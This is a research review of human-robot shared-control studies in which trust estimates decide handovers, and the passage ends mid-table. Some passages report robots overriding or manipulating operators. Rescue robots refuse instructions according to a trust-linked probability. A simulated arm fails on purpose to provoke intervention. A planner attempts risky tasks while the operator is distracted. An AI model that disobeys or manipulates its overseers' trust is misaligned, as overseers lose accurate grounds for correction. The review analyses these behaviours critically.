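The robot can still return to manual control if its self-confidence stays low. This happened after one failed attempt in a test with a simulated operator, who needed 60 seconds on average to help and failed 10% of the time. The second request for help was justified because the problem remained, but a strict timer would have delayed it. Roehr and Shi do not report the total number of switches.

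### Conflicts over control with real operators

The best evidence on how often control changes hands with real people comes from the two disaster-response experiments by Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin. Their software smooths the gap between the robot's speed and that of the ideal planner:

smoothed error = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

The researchers estimated from an earlier experiment that operators tended to change modes at an error of 0.07 metres per second. Software using this single threshold switched far too often in a small pilot experiment, so the team replaced the threshold with rules that grade the error as small, medium or large. The rules ignore a large error while the robot is reversing, since the operator may be backing out of a corner. An alarm and a spoken message announce each change of control.

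In the first experiment, with the simulated robot, artificial sensor noise hampered autonomous mode twice per trial, and the puzzles distracted the operator twice. The 16 participants had done the operator-only trials seven months earlier.

| Average result | Only the operator could switch | Either could switch | Only the software could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 418 s | 374 s | 392 s |
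| Workload (0 to 100) | 44 | 33 | 29 |
| Time per set of puzzles | 40 s | 34.5 s | 33 s |
| Mode switches | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Mixed-initiative control was faster than each of the other arrangements, and the differences were statistically significant. But the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches. Apart from the effect of practice, the participants may have been faster because knowing that the software would step in let them concentrate on the puzzles.

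The participants probably switched more often than the task required. When only the software could switch modes, about three switches were enough to finish faster than in the operator-only trials. People who switched often in one experiment also did so in the other (r = 0.85), and the number of switches was unrelated to performance. Chiou and colleagues suggest that personality or a preference for one mode may explain many of the switches. An estimator that treats every takeover as a loss of trust would be wrong about takeovers made for these reasons.

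In the second experiment, 12 people, 8 of whom had taken part before, controlled a real robot in a university building over Wi-Fi. They searched three areas for hazard signs and stuffed animals representing victims, and marked their finds on a floor plan.

| Average result | Teleoperation only | Only the operator could switch | Either could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 366 s | 328 s | 350 s |
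| Workload (0 to 100) | 39 | 26 | 30 |
| Mode switches | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Operator-chosen switching was faster than teleoperation (p < 0.01), and mixed-initiative control did not differ significantly in speed from either. Mixed-initiative control averaged 15.1 switches, compared with 9.1 for operator-chosen switching (p < 0.01). The software started 3.4 of the 15.1 and operators started the other 11.7, which is 2.6 more than when they alone could switch. Operators may have made these extra switches to take back control that the software had just removed. Participants described the software as intrusive at times, although many said they generally trusted it.

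Trials with more software-initiated switches tended to take longer (r = 0.68). Conflicts over control could have slowed people down, but the software may also have switched control more often for people who were already struggling.

After each switch, the software restarted its error calculation and could not switch again for a couple of seconds. This did not stop the conflicts, because an operator inspecting a sign needed more time than that, and the software could take over again when the pause ended. A longer pause would have reduced conflicts but also delayed useful switches.

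Chiou and colleagues recommend software that can detect a change of plan, and an interface that lets the operator refuse a handover in the middle of a manoeuvre. A simpler measure would be to start a longer timer only when the operator reverses a switch made by the software. Such a reversal is strong evidence that the software's assessment was wrong, whether speed or trust triggered the switch.

### Efficiency against awareness

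*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared robot-initiated and human-initiated switching in a simulated office. Participants either teleoperated the robot or monitored it while also doing a second task. Compared with human-initiated switching, robot-initiated switching made the task more efficient and reduced workload, but participants were less aware of the situation. The abstract does not specify what triggered the robot's switches.

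The result agrees with the experiment with Army pilots, who also understood the situation better when they made the handovers themselves. With field robots, the loss of awareness matters most just after a switch to teleoperation, when the operator has to steer a robot she may not have been following closely.

Operators can do well when they alone decide when to switch. In *Human Autonomy Teaming for ROV Shared Control*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues tested this with a remotely operated underwater vehicle. Twenty-eight students inspected a pipeline using a virtual-reality headset and a vest that let them feel the current. They could steer by moving their bodies or select a target and let the vehicle travel there. With this choice, they took an average of 148 seconds, compared with 180 for manual control and 210 for full autonomy. Full autonomy was at a disadvantage because the vehicle followed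 a fixed route and could not adapt to the currents.

The students occasionally took over from the autonomous vehicle, generally when they were close enough to see the target or when they preferred to go over a hill that the vehicle was about to go around. Going over the hill was not noticeably shorter or faster. The vehicle had not failed in either situation, so software that monitors only its performance would not have predicted these takeovers. Showing the students the planned route and expected travel time might have prevented some of them.

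### How many switches the studies report

The table gives averages for the experiments with several participants and totals for single runs. The last column shows who acted as the operator.

| System | What triggers a switch | Mode switches | Duration | Time per switch | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer, vehicle in a current | Cost of errors, control effort and workload | 7 | 471 s | 67 s | Mathematical model |
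| Spencer, vehicle among obstacles | Cost of approaching an obstacle | 3 requests for a path | Not reported | – | Simulated |
| Chiou and colleagues, simulated robot | Operator's choice | 10.4 | 418 s | 40 s | 16 people |
| Same robot | Slow progress | 3.1 | 392 s | 125 s | Same 16 people |
| Same robot | Either | 13.6 | 374 s | 28 s | Same 16 people |
| Chiou and colleagues, real robot | Operator's choice | 9.1 | 328 s | 36 s | 12 people |
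| Same robot | Either | 15.1 | 350 s | 23 s | Same 12 people |
| Clemson reconnaissance robots | Rise in estimated trust | 2 requests for a path | 572 time steps | – | One person |
| Roehr and Shi | Robot's self-confidence | Not reported | Not reported | – | Simulated |
| *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* | Robot or operator | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract | – | Real participants |
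| Xia and colleagues | Operator's choice | Not reported | 148 s | – | 28 students |

Only the Clemson system used a change in estimated trust as the trigger, and its two requests concerned path planning. The table therefore cannot show how often a trust threshold would switch a field robot between teleoperation and autonomous mode. Averages can also hide rapid switching, because seven switches in eight minutes could be evenly spread or could all happen in the first minute. Future studies could report the shortest interval between switches and how many switches the other side reversed within, say, ten seconds.

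### When the mode itself changes trust

The remedies above assume that trust changes independently of who is in control. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, found evidence against this. Twenty-four people guided a robot arm in the next room along a curved path while tapping a rhythm. The arm followed a weighted average of two commands:

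command = γ × robot's command + (1 − γ) × person's command

The study compared a γ of 0.8, which gives the robot most of the control, with a γ of 0.2. γ stayed fixed during each round, so there were no mode switches and no trust trigger. Participants reported higher trust (p < 0.001) and lower workload when the robot had more control, although their tapping and pupil measurements showed no clear difference.

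The robot had an exact copy of the correct path, and the average tracking error fell from 2.2 to 0.8 centimetres when the robot had more control. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have been responding to the better performance. An unreliable robot might have produced the opposite result.

If the effect does carry over to a competent field robot, teleoperation would lower trust and autonomous mode would raise it. Under a rule that gives the operator control when trust is low, the system would then tend to stay in its current mode. This would make rapid switching less likely, but an operator who took over because of one brief fault might still be steering long after the robot had recovered.

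The same effect could cause continual switching under a rule that gives the operator control when trust is high. Human control would lower trust and return control to the robot, which would raise trust again. Separate thresholds would slow this cycle but not remove its cause. A designer would need to measure how much each mode usually changes a person's trust, and adjust the trust estimate for that change before comparing it with a threshold.

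## What trust-triggered systems did in trials

Few researchers have tested trust-triggered systems with real operators. The largest trial is Xu's study of the TACtiC program, in which 46 people supervised a simulated drone. When trust drops, TACtiC slows the robot and smooths its steering. It does not hand over control, so the study tests whether trust is a useful trigger but not whether handing over control would help.

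### The simulated drone

Participants came from McGill University's School of Computer Science, and most were graduate students in robotics. On average, they rated their competence at steering a vehicle through a camera at 32%. They had to keep the drone above a boundary, such as a highway or a coastline, in scenes made from satellite images. They could steer at any time, but while they did, the on-screen score grew at a tenth of its normal rate, which encouraged them to give control back.

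Each participant worked with the mild and strong versions of TACtiC, and with a baseline that did not estimate trust or react to it. All three learned from the operator's corrections. In earlier studies, Xu had found that a robot with this ability worked more efficiently with people than one that experts had tuned in advance, so the baseline was already capable.

After practising, participants flew five sessions that supplied the data for their personal trust models and thresholds. They then flew the same three routes with each version. Xu counterbalanced the order so that practice would not favour one version. Participants knew that some drones would react to their trust, but the versions were labelled only A, B and C, and nothing on the screen showed when a drone had become cautious.

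The table compares the averages for the two trust-responsive versions with the baseline.

| Measure | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered around the correct path | Larger | Larger |
| Interventions | Fewer | Fewer |
| Perceived effort to collaborate | Higher | Higher |
| Trust rating | Higher | Lower |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Xu points out that the drones reacted to trust only briefly and occasionally, so the three versions behaved identically most of the time.

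Xu also ranked the versions for each participant. The objective ranking combined coverage with interventions, and the subjective ranking combined perceived collaboration with trust. Rankings can show a small advantage that many participants share, even if it is hard to see in the averages.

| Ranking | Best to worst | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Mild, strong, baseline | 0.061 |
| Subjective | Mild, baseline, strong | 0.003 |

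In the subjective ranking, a follow-up test found that the mild version ranked significantly better than both of the others. The published statistics imply that its average rank was about 1.6, where 2 would mean no preference. In the objective ranking, its average was about 1.7 at best. Xu treats both advantages as confirmed, but the objective one is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

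Participants trusted the strong version least, although they recognized that it was trying to cooperate. Its extremely low speed and delayed reactions frustrated many of them. This is a danger for any robot that becomes more cautious when trust falls, because the caution may lower trust further and keep the robot cautious.

It is unclear why the trust-responsive versions did better on average. Xu suggests that they prompted operators to step in sooner, when mistakes were easier to correct. But several participants praised these drones for following a winding coast smoothly, without turning into every inlet. That benefit would come from the smoothing, so a drone that always smoothed its steering might have shown it too. The results cannot show that the trust estimate itself made a difference, because the study had no version that became cautious at random moments or whenever its own camera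 lost the boundary.

The lower speed also makes the intervention count harder to interpret. Sessions had a time limit, and a slower drone meets fewer bends per minute, so it may need fewer corrections. Dividing the count by the distance flown would remove this effect.

The trust models worked about as well as in Xu's earlier study of roboticists, with an average error of 0.14 for trust ratings in the sessions with the three versions. They were right about whether the operator was intervening 73% of the time and about the trust buttons 58% of the time. The 73% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often people intervened. If an operator steered in a quarter of the time steps, a program that always predicted "no intervention" would be right 75% of the time.

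### The self-driving vehicle

Twelve of the 46 participants later used the mild and baseline versions in a real vehicle, an electric research car worth over a million US dollars. They supervised it from the passenger seat, so they intervened by steering manually rather than by teleoperation. The course was a one-kilometre gravel circuit at the Canadian Space Agency, with narrow passages, junctions, parked cars and a water-filled ditch beside the road.

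Each person drove one practice lap with the baseline version, then one lap with each version in random order. The trust models and measures came from the drone study, except that lap time replaced area covered.

| Measure | Mild version compared with baseline | Same direction as in the drone study? |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Faster laps on average | Yes |
| Interventions | About the same | No |
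| Perceived effort to collaborate | Higher | Yes |
| Trust rating | Higher | Yes |

Again, no single measure differed significantly, and this time the rankings did not either (p = 0.564 for the objective ranking and p = 0.248 for the subjective one). If there were no ties, the published statistics correspond to 7 of the 12 people ranking the mild version first on the objective measures and 8 of 12 on the subjective ones. Chance alone would lead at least 8 of 12 to rank the mild version first about 19% of the time. The trial therefore adds little evidence of a benefit, though it does not rule one out.

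Lap time is also a questionable measure of performance here, because participants set the car's normal speed themselves. Many kept to 2 to 6 km/h during practice, and only four ever felt comfortable at the 20 km/h maximum. A faster lap may reflect a participant's greater comfort rather than better road-following by the car. The software also counted each reduction in speed as a report of lost trust, although a participant might slow down before a narrow gap without trusting the car any less.

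Xu attributes the similar number of interventions to the obstacles and to participants' caution in an expensive vehicle. Both are plausible. If people steer past every parked car as a precaution, the number of interventions will hardly depend on how the robot reacts to trust.

Xu mentions that some people improved far more than the average, performing over 50% better in the drone study and driving laps 30% faster in the vehicle. Such cases are expected when results vary widely between people, and they do not show who would benefit in future.

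### Allocating control by trust and self-confidence

Hamed Saeidi and Yue Wang of Clemson University worked on a rule that switches the whole robot between manual and autonomous control. *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems* (Saeidi and Wang, 2015) based the decision on the operator's trust in the robot and the operator's self-confidence, the two quantities in Lee and Moray's account. Such a rule could give a skilled pilot manual control when a fixed trust threshold would keep the robot autonomous.

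The software calculates trust from objective measures of how the person and the robot work together, so its estimate is closer to the trust the robot deserves than to the operator's attitude. Wang (2017) explains this choice in *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems*. People who trust a robot too much or too little give it the wrong share of the work, which lowers performance and raises their workload, so a decision aid should resemble human judgement without sharing its biases. However, a switching rule based on this estimate may keep a capable robot in autonomous mode while its operator grows more uneasy.

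Saeidi and Wang concluded from experiments that the rule could reproduce the way people divide control. Because a rule that copies people may also copy their poor choices, the researchers added a program that compares possible future sequences of manual and autonomous control and gradually leads the operator towards a more effective pattern. They demonstrated this correction only in simulations.

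In the later *A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems*, Saeidi, Wagner and Wang (2017) had the operator and the software steer at the same time, with no threshold for switching between them. Calculated trust in the robot sets the weights of the manual and autonomous commands. A separate score for how far the robot should trust the operator adjusts the force the operator feels through the hand control, partly to reduce physical effort.

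Changing these weights during operation can make the robot unstable. Force feedback that arrives late over a slow link may push the operator's hand, which sends a new command, which produces more force. Wang describes a safeguard based on energy, which requires that no part of the system puts out more energy than it takes in:

energy out ≤ energy in

Engineers call such a part passive. When passive parts are connected correctly, the whole system is passive too, so it cannot amplify its own oscillations. This keeps the machine stable but does not ensure that the operator understands or likes what the machine is doing.

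Wang also describes an extension to several robots, in which the person steers the robot with the highest trust level and the others follow it. If two robots have nearly equal trust scores, the leader could change repeatedly. The energy rule helps keep the group stable during these changes, but the operator might still lose track of which robot they are steering.

Saeidi tested both the switching rule and the force-feedback design with human operators. The trust-based aids generally improved the robot's performance and reduced workload compared with having operators allocate control themselves, and participants generally preferred the aids. Some of this benefit may come from having one fewer decision to make. In the experiment by Chiou and colleagues, software that switched modes when a robot was slow also reduced workload, without estimating trust. Comparing a trust trigger with a speed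 trigger would show whether estimating trust adds any benefit.

### Rescue robots that can refuse an instruction

In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, Li and Zhang (2023) tested trust-responsive robots in a simulated search-and-rescue game. Sixteen students each worked with two robots to find and treat victims in buildings after an earthquake. One building had a gas leak that only the robots could detect and that would eventually cause an explosion.

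The person could tell a robot which building to go to, but the robot could refuse if it had a more urgent task. Li and Zhang define a robot's autonomy level as the probability that it refuses an instruction that conflicts with its own reasoning, so at a level of 0.9 it refuses nine out of ten such instructions. The robot always drives itself, and only the choice of destination shifts between person and robot. The autonomy level rises and falls continuously with the trust estimate, with no threshold at which control switches.

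The estimate comes only from the timing and type of messages between the person and the robots, which makes the method suitable for distant robots with a poor link. The software models how often each kind of message occurs:

message rate = base rate × exp(θ₁S₁ + θ₂S₂ + …)

Each S is a possible influence, such as the number of similar past messages or the person's trust in that robot, and each θ is its weight. If trust is on a scale from 0 to 1 and its weight for status questions is −2, a person with trust of 0.9 would ask "What are you doing?" a fifth as often as a person with trust of 0.1. The software learns the weights from a practice phase in which participants also rate their trust. During the game, it calculates which level of trust best fits the latest messages.

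When trust is low at the start, or drops after a surprising decision, the robots try to repair it by, for example, explaining a refusal, asking for confirmation or stating the probability of danger. In the baseline version, each robot instead kept a fixed autonomy level based on the trust the participant reported after practice.

With the trust-responsive robots, participants finished almost every game without an explosion, a significantly higher success rate than with the baseline (p < .001). They also sent fewer commands (p < .05). Game duration did not differ significantly, but Li and Zhang timed only successful games, which leaves out the baseline team's worst ones. All 16 participants preferred the trust-responsive robots, though two said that people should still be able to override them.

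These are the clearest gains in any of the trials. They show that the system as a whole worked in this game, but the study did not separate the effect of adapting to trust from the effect of disobeying and explaining. Participants tended to trust the robots little at first, so the baseline robots would often have obeyed instructions to leave the gas leak alone. Robots with a high fixed autonomy level might have prevented just as many explosions. The repair messages also told participants about dangers they could not detect themselves.

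### Gradual adjustment compared with switching

*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024), a study from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and the University of Liverpool, describes a mobile robot that continuously adjusts its degree of automation. The adjustment depends on two calculated values, the person's trust in the robot and the robot's trust in the person. In a navigation task with 20 people, continuous adjustment reduced workload by 14.3% and improved usability ratings by 9.9% compared with binary switching between manual and automatic control.

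This is evidence against abrupt handovers, including those that a trust threshold would trigger. Its strength depends on the switching rule used in the comparison, because almost any gradual method would look good against a badly placed threshold. The two percentages also describe the operators' experience, so a designer would still want to know how often the robot went off course under each method.

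Other recent trials adapted to the operator but did not use trust to decide when control should shift. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Trust Dynamics Prediction Model for Teleoperated Human-Robot Interaction* (Garcia Cardenas and Tapus, 2025) tracked blinking, skin conductance and facial temperature while people teleoperated a robot. The software adjusted its guidance to the person's state, which raised trust and improved performance, but the person kept control throughout. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), control of a two-armed robot shifted between 30 participants and the software, but the study concerned the operators' emotional state, not their trust. The handles gave a tactile signal when the software was assisting, and a similar signal might help a field operator notice a mode switch without looking at the screen.

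None of these trials took place at sea or in a real rescue. Xu's came closest to field conditions, using a vehicle on a gravel track, but its operators sat inside the vehicle.

### What a fall in interventions means

Xu interprets fewer interventions as lower workload and therefore better teamwork. This is correct if the robot makes fewer mistakes, or if the operator stops correcting a robot that was already doing well. Several participants in Xu's studies kept intervening unnecessarily, even when the robot was tracking the boundary excellently.

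But interventions also fall when operators stop noticing mistakes, so a low count doesn't prove that the automation is performing well. Lee and See mention an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the plane.

One participant in the vehicle trial recalled being so busy pressing the trust buttons that "it dawned on me pretty late that I was not actually in control", and added that this had felt unusually comfortable. Xu presents the remark as praise for the car, but it also describes a supervisor who did not know for a while who was driving.

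The following invented numbers show how the same fall in interventions can have opposite meanings.

| | Before | After: better teamwork | After: missed corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot failures | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Failures the operator corrected | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total interventions | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Failures the operator missed | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Interventions fall by half in both cases, so researchers can distinguish them only with a record of the failures. The robot alone cannot supply this record, because it may report no fault while following the wrong shoreline. In simulations, researchers can compare the robot's path with a correct one, as Xu did to measure coverage. They can also plan failures in advance so that every operator faces the same ones. Outdoors, they would probably need an independent position record or an observer who marks failures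 on video.

Overall task performance is an easier check. In Xu's drone study, average coverage rose and interventions fell, which is more consistent with better teamwork than with missed corrections, although neither change was significant. In Li and Zhang's game, people sent fewer commands and had fewer explosions. They may have sent fewer commands partly because the robots kept refusing them, but the team's performance evidently did not suffer. A total score can still hide a rare, serious mistake. For example, a drone may cover more coastline on average but fly inland once without anyone noticing.

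Measuring the time between a failure and the operator's response would test Xu's explanation for the drone results. If cautious robots prompt people to step in sooner, this delay should shrink, and each intervention should be shorter. Session averages cannot show either effect.

Knowing where the operator's attention went also helps in interpreting a trial. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), people tracked a target while supervising a robot that collected objects. In such an experiment, a better tracking score is an improvement if the operator still corrects the robot's failures, but if more failures go uncorrected, the operator has gained that score by neglecting the robot.

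When people can switch modes freely, researchers can also check whether they use autonomy more when the robot is likely to succeed. Conlon and colleagues found that accurate reports of a robot's chances of success brought people's use of autonomy closer to the robot's actual proficiency. Researchers testing trust-triggered switching could similarly compare operators' interventions on easy and difficult stretches. A useful system should reduce interventions where the robot is reliable and leave them unchanged, or even increase them, where it tends to fail.

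## Planning requests for help from a model of trust

A designer can choose a trust threshold by hand or fit it to an operator's past behaviour. Alternatively, the robot's software can estimate how each option, such as acting alone or asking for help, will affect the operator's trust, the chance of an intervention and the success of the task. It then picks the option with the best expected result over time.

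In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) used this method for a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. The robot has wheels and an arm, and a real operator watches it through several camera views. For each object, the robot either tries alone or asks for help. When it asks, the operator teleoperates the arm with a joystick to collect the object. When it tries alone, the operator can let it continue or take over the arm.

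Some objects are hard to reach because an obstacle blocks the direct path. The robot succeeds with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones. The team earns 3 points when the robot collects an object alone and loses 4 when it fails. A request for help earns 1 point and an intervention earns nothing.

The researchers built the model using data from 33 college students, after excluding six others who were inattentive or did not follow the instructions. The robot asked for help at random, with 10% of easy objects and 33% of hard ones. The researchers treated trust as either high or low, and used the operators' interventions to estimate how it changes and how it affects behaviour. Operators let the robot continue with hard objects 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. They almost always let it continue with easy objects.

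### How the software chooses

The software treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. "Partially observable" means that the software cannot observe everything that matters, in this case trust. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the latest choice, not on the longer history. The software stores a belief, which is the probability that the operator's trust is high, and updates it after every object. For hard objects, it uses these estimates:

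| What happened | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded alone | 100% | 64% |
| The robot failed, or the operator intervened | 67% | 12% |
| The robot asked for help | 100% | 13% |

The following illustrative decision uses the study's estimates with an invented belief of 0.6. The next object is hard.

1. If the operator lets the robot continue, the expected score is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points.
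2. She may intervene, which earns nothing. The expected score is therefore 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.18 if her trust is high, and 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.54 if it is low.
3. With a belief of 0.6, trying alone is worth 0.6 × 1.18 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.92 points.
4. Asking for help is worth 1 point, so the robot asks.

The full calculation also includes the points the team expects from later objects, which depend on the operator's future trust. Here, a request would raise the belief to 0.65, and an attempt would leave it at 0.66 on average, so later objects hardly affect the choice. After three consecutive requests for help with hard objects, the belief reaches 0.74. Trying alone is then worth slightly more than 1 point, so the robot attempts the next hard object itself.

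### The plan is a threshold

The software computed the best choice for every possible belief, which is the probability that the operator's trust is high. Under the resulting plan, the robot never asks for help with an easy object, and it asks for help with a hard one unless the belief is above about 0.73. The plan therefore amounts to a level threshold, but on this probability rather than on the amount of trust. By the curve that Mangalindan and colleagues fitted to operators' own trust ratings, a belief of 0.73 corresponds to a rating of about 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10.

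Considering only the next object, as in steps 1 to 4, also gives a threshold of 0.73. Looking further ahead made more difference in a smaller first version of the study, *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* by Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava. There, considering only the next object gives a threshold of about 0.84, while the full plan lowers it to about 0.75. This is probably because, in that model, a success with a hard object always restored low trust, which made attempts more attractive.

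The researchers tested only two levels of difficulty. If the scores and the operators' behaviour stayed the same, the calculation for a single object would give these rules at other success rates:

| Robot's success rate | When the robot should ask |
|---|---|
| 70% | Always |
| 75% | When the belief is below 0.73 |
| 80% | When the belief is below 0.38 |
| 85% | When the belief is below 0.16 |
| 95% | Never |

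Trust affects the decision only when the success rate is between about 72% and 90%. Within that range, the threshold is very sensitive to errors in the estimated success rate. If the designer assumes an 80% success rate when the true rate is 75%, the robot will use a threshold of 0.38 instead of 0.73.

The threshold also depends on the scores the designer sets, which reflect a judgement about how to value the operator's effort. A request and an intervention both end with the operator steering the arm, but a request earns 1 point and an intervention earns nothing. If requests also earned nothing, the robot would have a higher expected score for the next object by trying alone, at any level of trust.

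### Planning for a busy operator

Mangalindan and Srivastava extended the task by having operators keep a cursor inside a moving ball while they supervised the robot. Trust in this model is a number that changes after each object:

next trust = 0.92 × current trust + effect of the latest event

For hard objects, the effect is +0.78 after a success, +0.52 after a request and −0.43 after a failure. An intervention has an effect of −0.12. A second equation tracks how engaged the operator is in following the ball.

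The software uses model predictive control to choose each action. It predicts the results of different sequences of actions over the next five objects and finds the sequence with the highest expected score. It carries out only the first action in that sequence, then updates its estimates and plans again. Spencer's underwater vehicle chose between autonomous and manual control in a similar way, but without a trust estimate.

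Under the resulting plan, the robot never asks for help with easy objects. With hard objects, it always asks when the operator's engagement in the tracking task is below 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Above that, it asks only when trust is below a threshold, which falls as engagement rises. An operator absorbed in the tracking task is less likely to intervene, so the robot's attempt is more likely to proceed and earn points.

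This makes sense given how the experiment is scored, but it could be dangerous in the field. The robot takes on more hard objects alone when the operator is least likely to notice a failure. In the experiment, a failure loses 4 points whether or not she is watching closely. A rover that gets stuck while its operator is busy may suffer more damage than one whose operator reacts immediately, and the designer would have to include that difference in the score.

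### Performance and interventions

Each of the three studies used new participants and compared the trust-based plan with a baseline that ignored trust. The scores are not comparable across studies because the tasks and the number of objects differed.

| | First version | Larger version | With tracking task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People used to fit the model | 9 | 33 | 11 |
| People in the comparison | 5 | 18 | 5 |
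| Baseline's rule for hard objects | Always ask | Never ask | Never ask |
| Median score, trust-based plan | 57 | 84 | 65.75 |
| Median score, baseline | 51 | 69 | 57 |

The larger version has the most convincing result (p = 0.0007). The first version is also useful because its baseline made the opposite mistake, so the trust-based plan has now done better than both a robot that asked for help too often and one that never asked.

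With the tracking task, operators intervened 16 times in 150 objects under the trust-based plan and 23 times in 150 under the baseline. Mangalindan and colleagues also report fewer interventions in the larger version but give no count. Some of this reduction is automatic, since an operator who is already steering at the robot's request cannot intervene. The researchers would have to add up requests and interventions to find out whether operators did less manual work.

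None of the baselines used a trust threshold set by hand. Because the computed plan is a threshold, a designer who chose 0.7 might have obtained nearly the same results. Planning does provide a reason for the number, and it also shows that easy objects need no trust threshold.

The model describes an average operator. In the first version, Mangalindan and colleagues noticed that some people lost trust easily, often intervened even with easy objects, and had low scores with both robots. Fitting the model to each operator might help these people but would require much more data per person.

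### Whether asking for help raises trust

All three studies suggest that asking for help with a hard object can raise trust. Mangalindan and colleagues think operators see such a robot as careful. The evidence is stronger because the robot asked for help at random in the first stage of each study, rather than mainly when trust was already changing.

The size of a request's effect on low trust is very uncertain. In the first version, a request changed low trust to high 44% of the time. In the larger version, the estimate was only 13%, almost the same as the 12% after a failure or an intervention. Its uncertainty was 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. Requests more clearly help by preserving high trust, which stayed high after every request but only 67% of the time after a failure or an intervention.

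The equation from the tracking study supports the same conclusion. A request adds 0.52 to trust, but trust also shrinks by 8% at each step. A request therefore raises trust from 5 to 5.12 but lowers it from 8 to 7.88, and the two effects cancel at 6.5. For easy objects, a request adds only 0.26, so trust falls unless it is below about 3.3.

In the larger version, operators also filled in a trust questionnaire before and after working with each robot. The average score was 44 beforehand, 44.9 after the baseline and 50.7 after the trust-based plan. The difference between the two robots was statistically significant (p = 0.034). The requests for help may have raised the score, but a robot that leaves difficult objects to the operator also has fewer chances to fail in front of them.

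### Planning requests without a trust estimate

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) planned a real field robot's requests for help without modelling trust. Twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while they also checked photographs of objects it had detected. When the robot asked for help, the operator could mark a point on a map. The robot went there by itself and then resumed exploring, so the operator briefly took over part of the path planning but not the steering.

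The software had learned from 134 simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help. Jiang and colleagues compared it with fixed rules that triggered an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| Average result | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
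| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Trust rating | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The learned requests came at better moments and led to more exploration with fewer alerts and less workload, but trust did not differ significantly (p = 0.331).

Jiang and colleagues also simulated applying fixed thresholds to the two learned predictions. With simulated expert operators, the robot explored 199 square metres under the original rules, 219 with thresholds on the predictions and 232 with full planning. About 60% of the improvement thus came from better signals, and the rest from planning. Adding a trust estimate to the same robot would show whether trust further improves the timing of its requests for help.

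### Building trust before a risky action

An earlier experiment showed that planning over trust can reduce interventions. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues used a robot arm to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The arm was not a field robot, and it never asked for help. The person could stop it and remove the object by hand, so each time they took over the handling of only one object.

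The robot earned the most for the glass but lost the most if it broke. A baseline planner that ignored trust started with the glass, and many people stopped the robot. The trust-based planner started with the bottles, which people were willing to leave to the robot, and attempted the glass last.

In an online experiment, 201 people watched videos and chose whether to intervene. The trust-based order reduced the intervention rate by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. Another 20 people worked with the real arm, and the reductions were 100% for the can and 71% for the glass. The trust-based planner also scored significantly higher in both experiments.

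The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary and any increase in trust was justified. A designer could have produced the same order by giving the robot a simple rule to start with unbreakable objects. The experiments show that the order of actions matters, but not that the robot needs to estimate trust to find a good one.

The plan changed in simulations where the robot dropped the glass 90% of the time. When the simulated person seemed too trusting, the robot deliberately failed to pick up the bottles so that the person would step in before it reached the glass. The robot's planner averaged −1.33 points, compared with −1.67 for one that tried to maximize trust. The difference was small, but it shows that maximizing trust does not always maximize team performance.

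Chen and colleagues had their robot arm fail deliberately as a warning, partly because it could not speak. They also argue that people may ignore a direct warning after a long run of successes. A request for help would avoid both problems, because the robot stops and leaves the glass to the person.

### Following trust or shaping it

These planners raise the question of whether a robot should simply adapt to the operator's trust or try to change it. Li and Zhang argue that a robot that only matches its autonomy to trust will be underused. An operator with little trust may stop using a capable robot or control every detail of its work, which adds to her workload.

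The estimates for hard objects give some support for this. When trust was low, a success by the robot alone was the event most likely to restore it, at 64%. A robot that always hands over when trust is low never has such a success, so trust may stay low long after the original problem is gone.

Li and Zhang would match autonomy to trust only while the relationship is stable. At other times, they would have the robot try to build or repair trust before giving up its autonomy, using messages like those in their rescue game. Because the comparison robots in that game kept a fixed level of autonomy, the results do not show whether their approach works better than the continuous matching they criticize.

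The main objection is that a robot that acts to raise trust may raise it beyond what its reliability warrants. An explanation can restore an operator's confidence without making the next failure less likely, and she may then stop watching a robot that still needs supervision.

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, provide an example. Sixteen people in an online experiment chose between sending a simulated hospital robot to deliver medicine alone and teleoperating it. The robot failed in 25% of autonomous deliveries and then displayed one of four kinds of message:

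| Message after a failure | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
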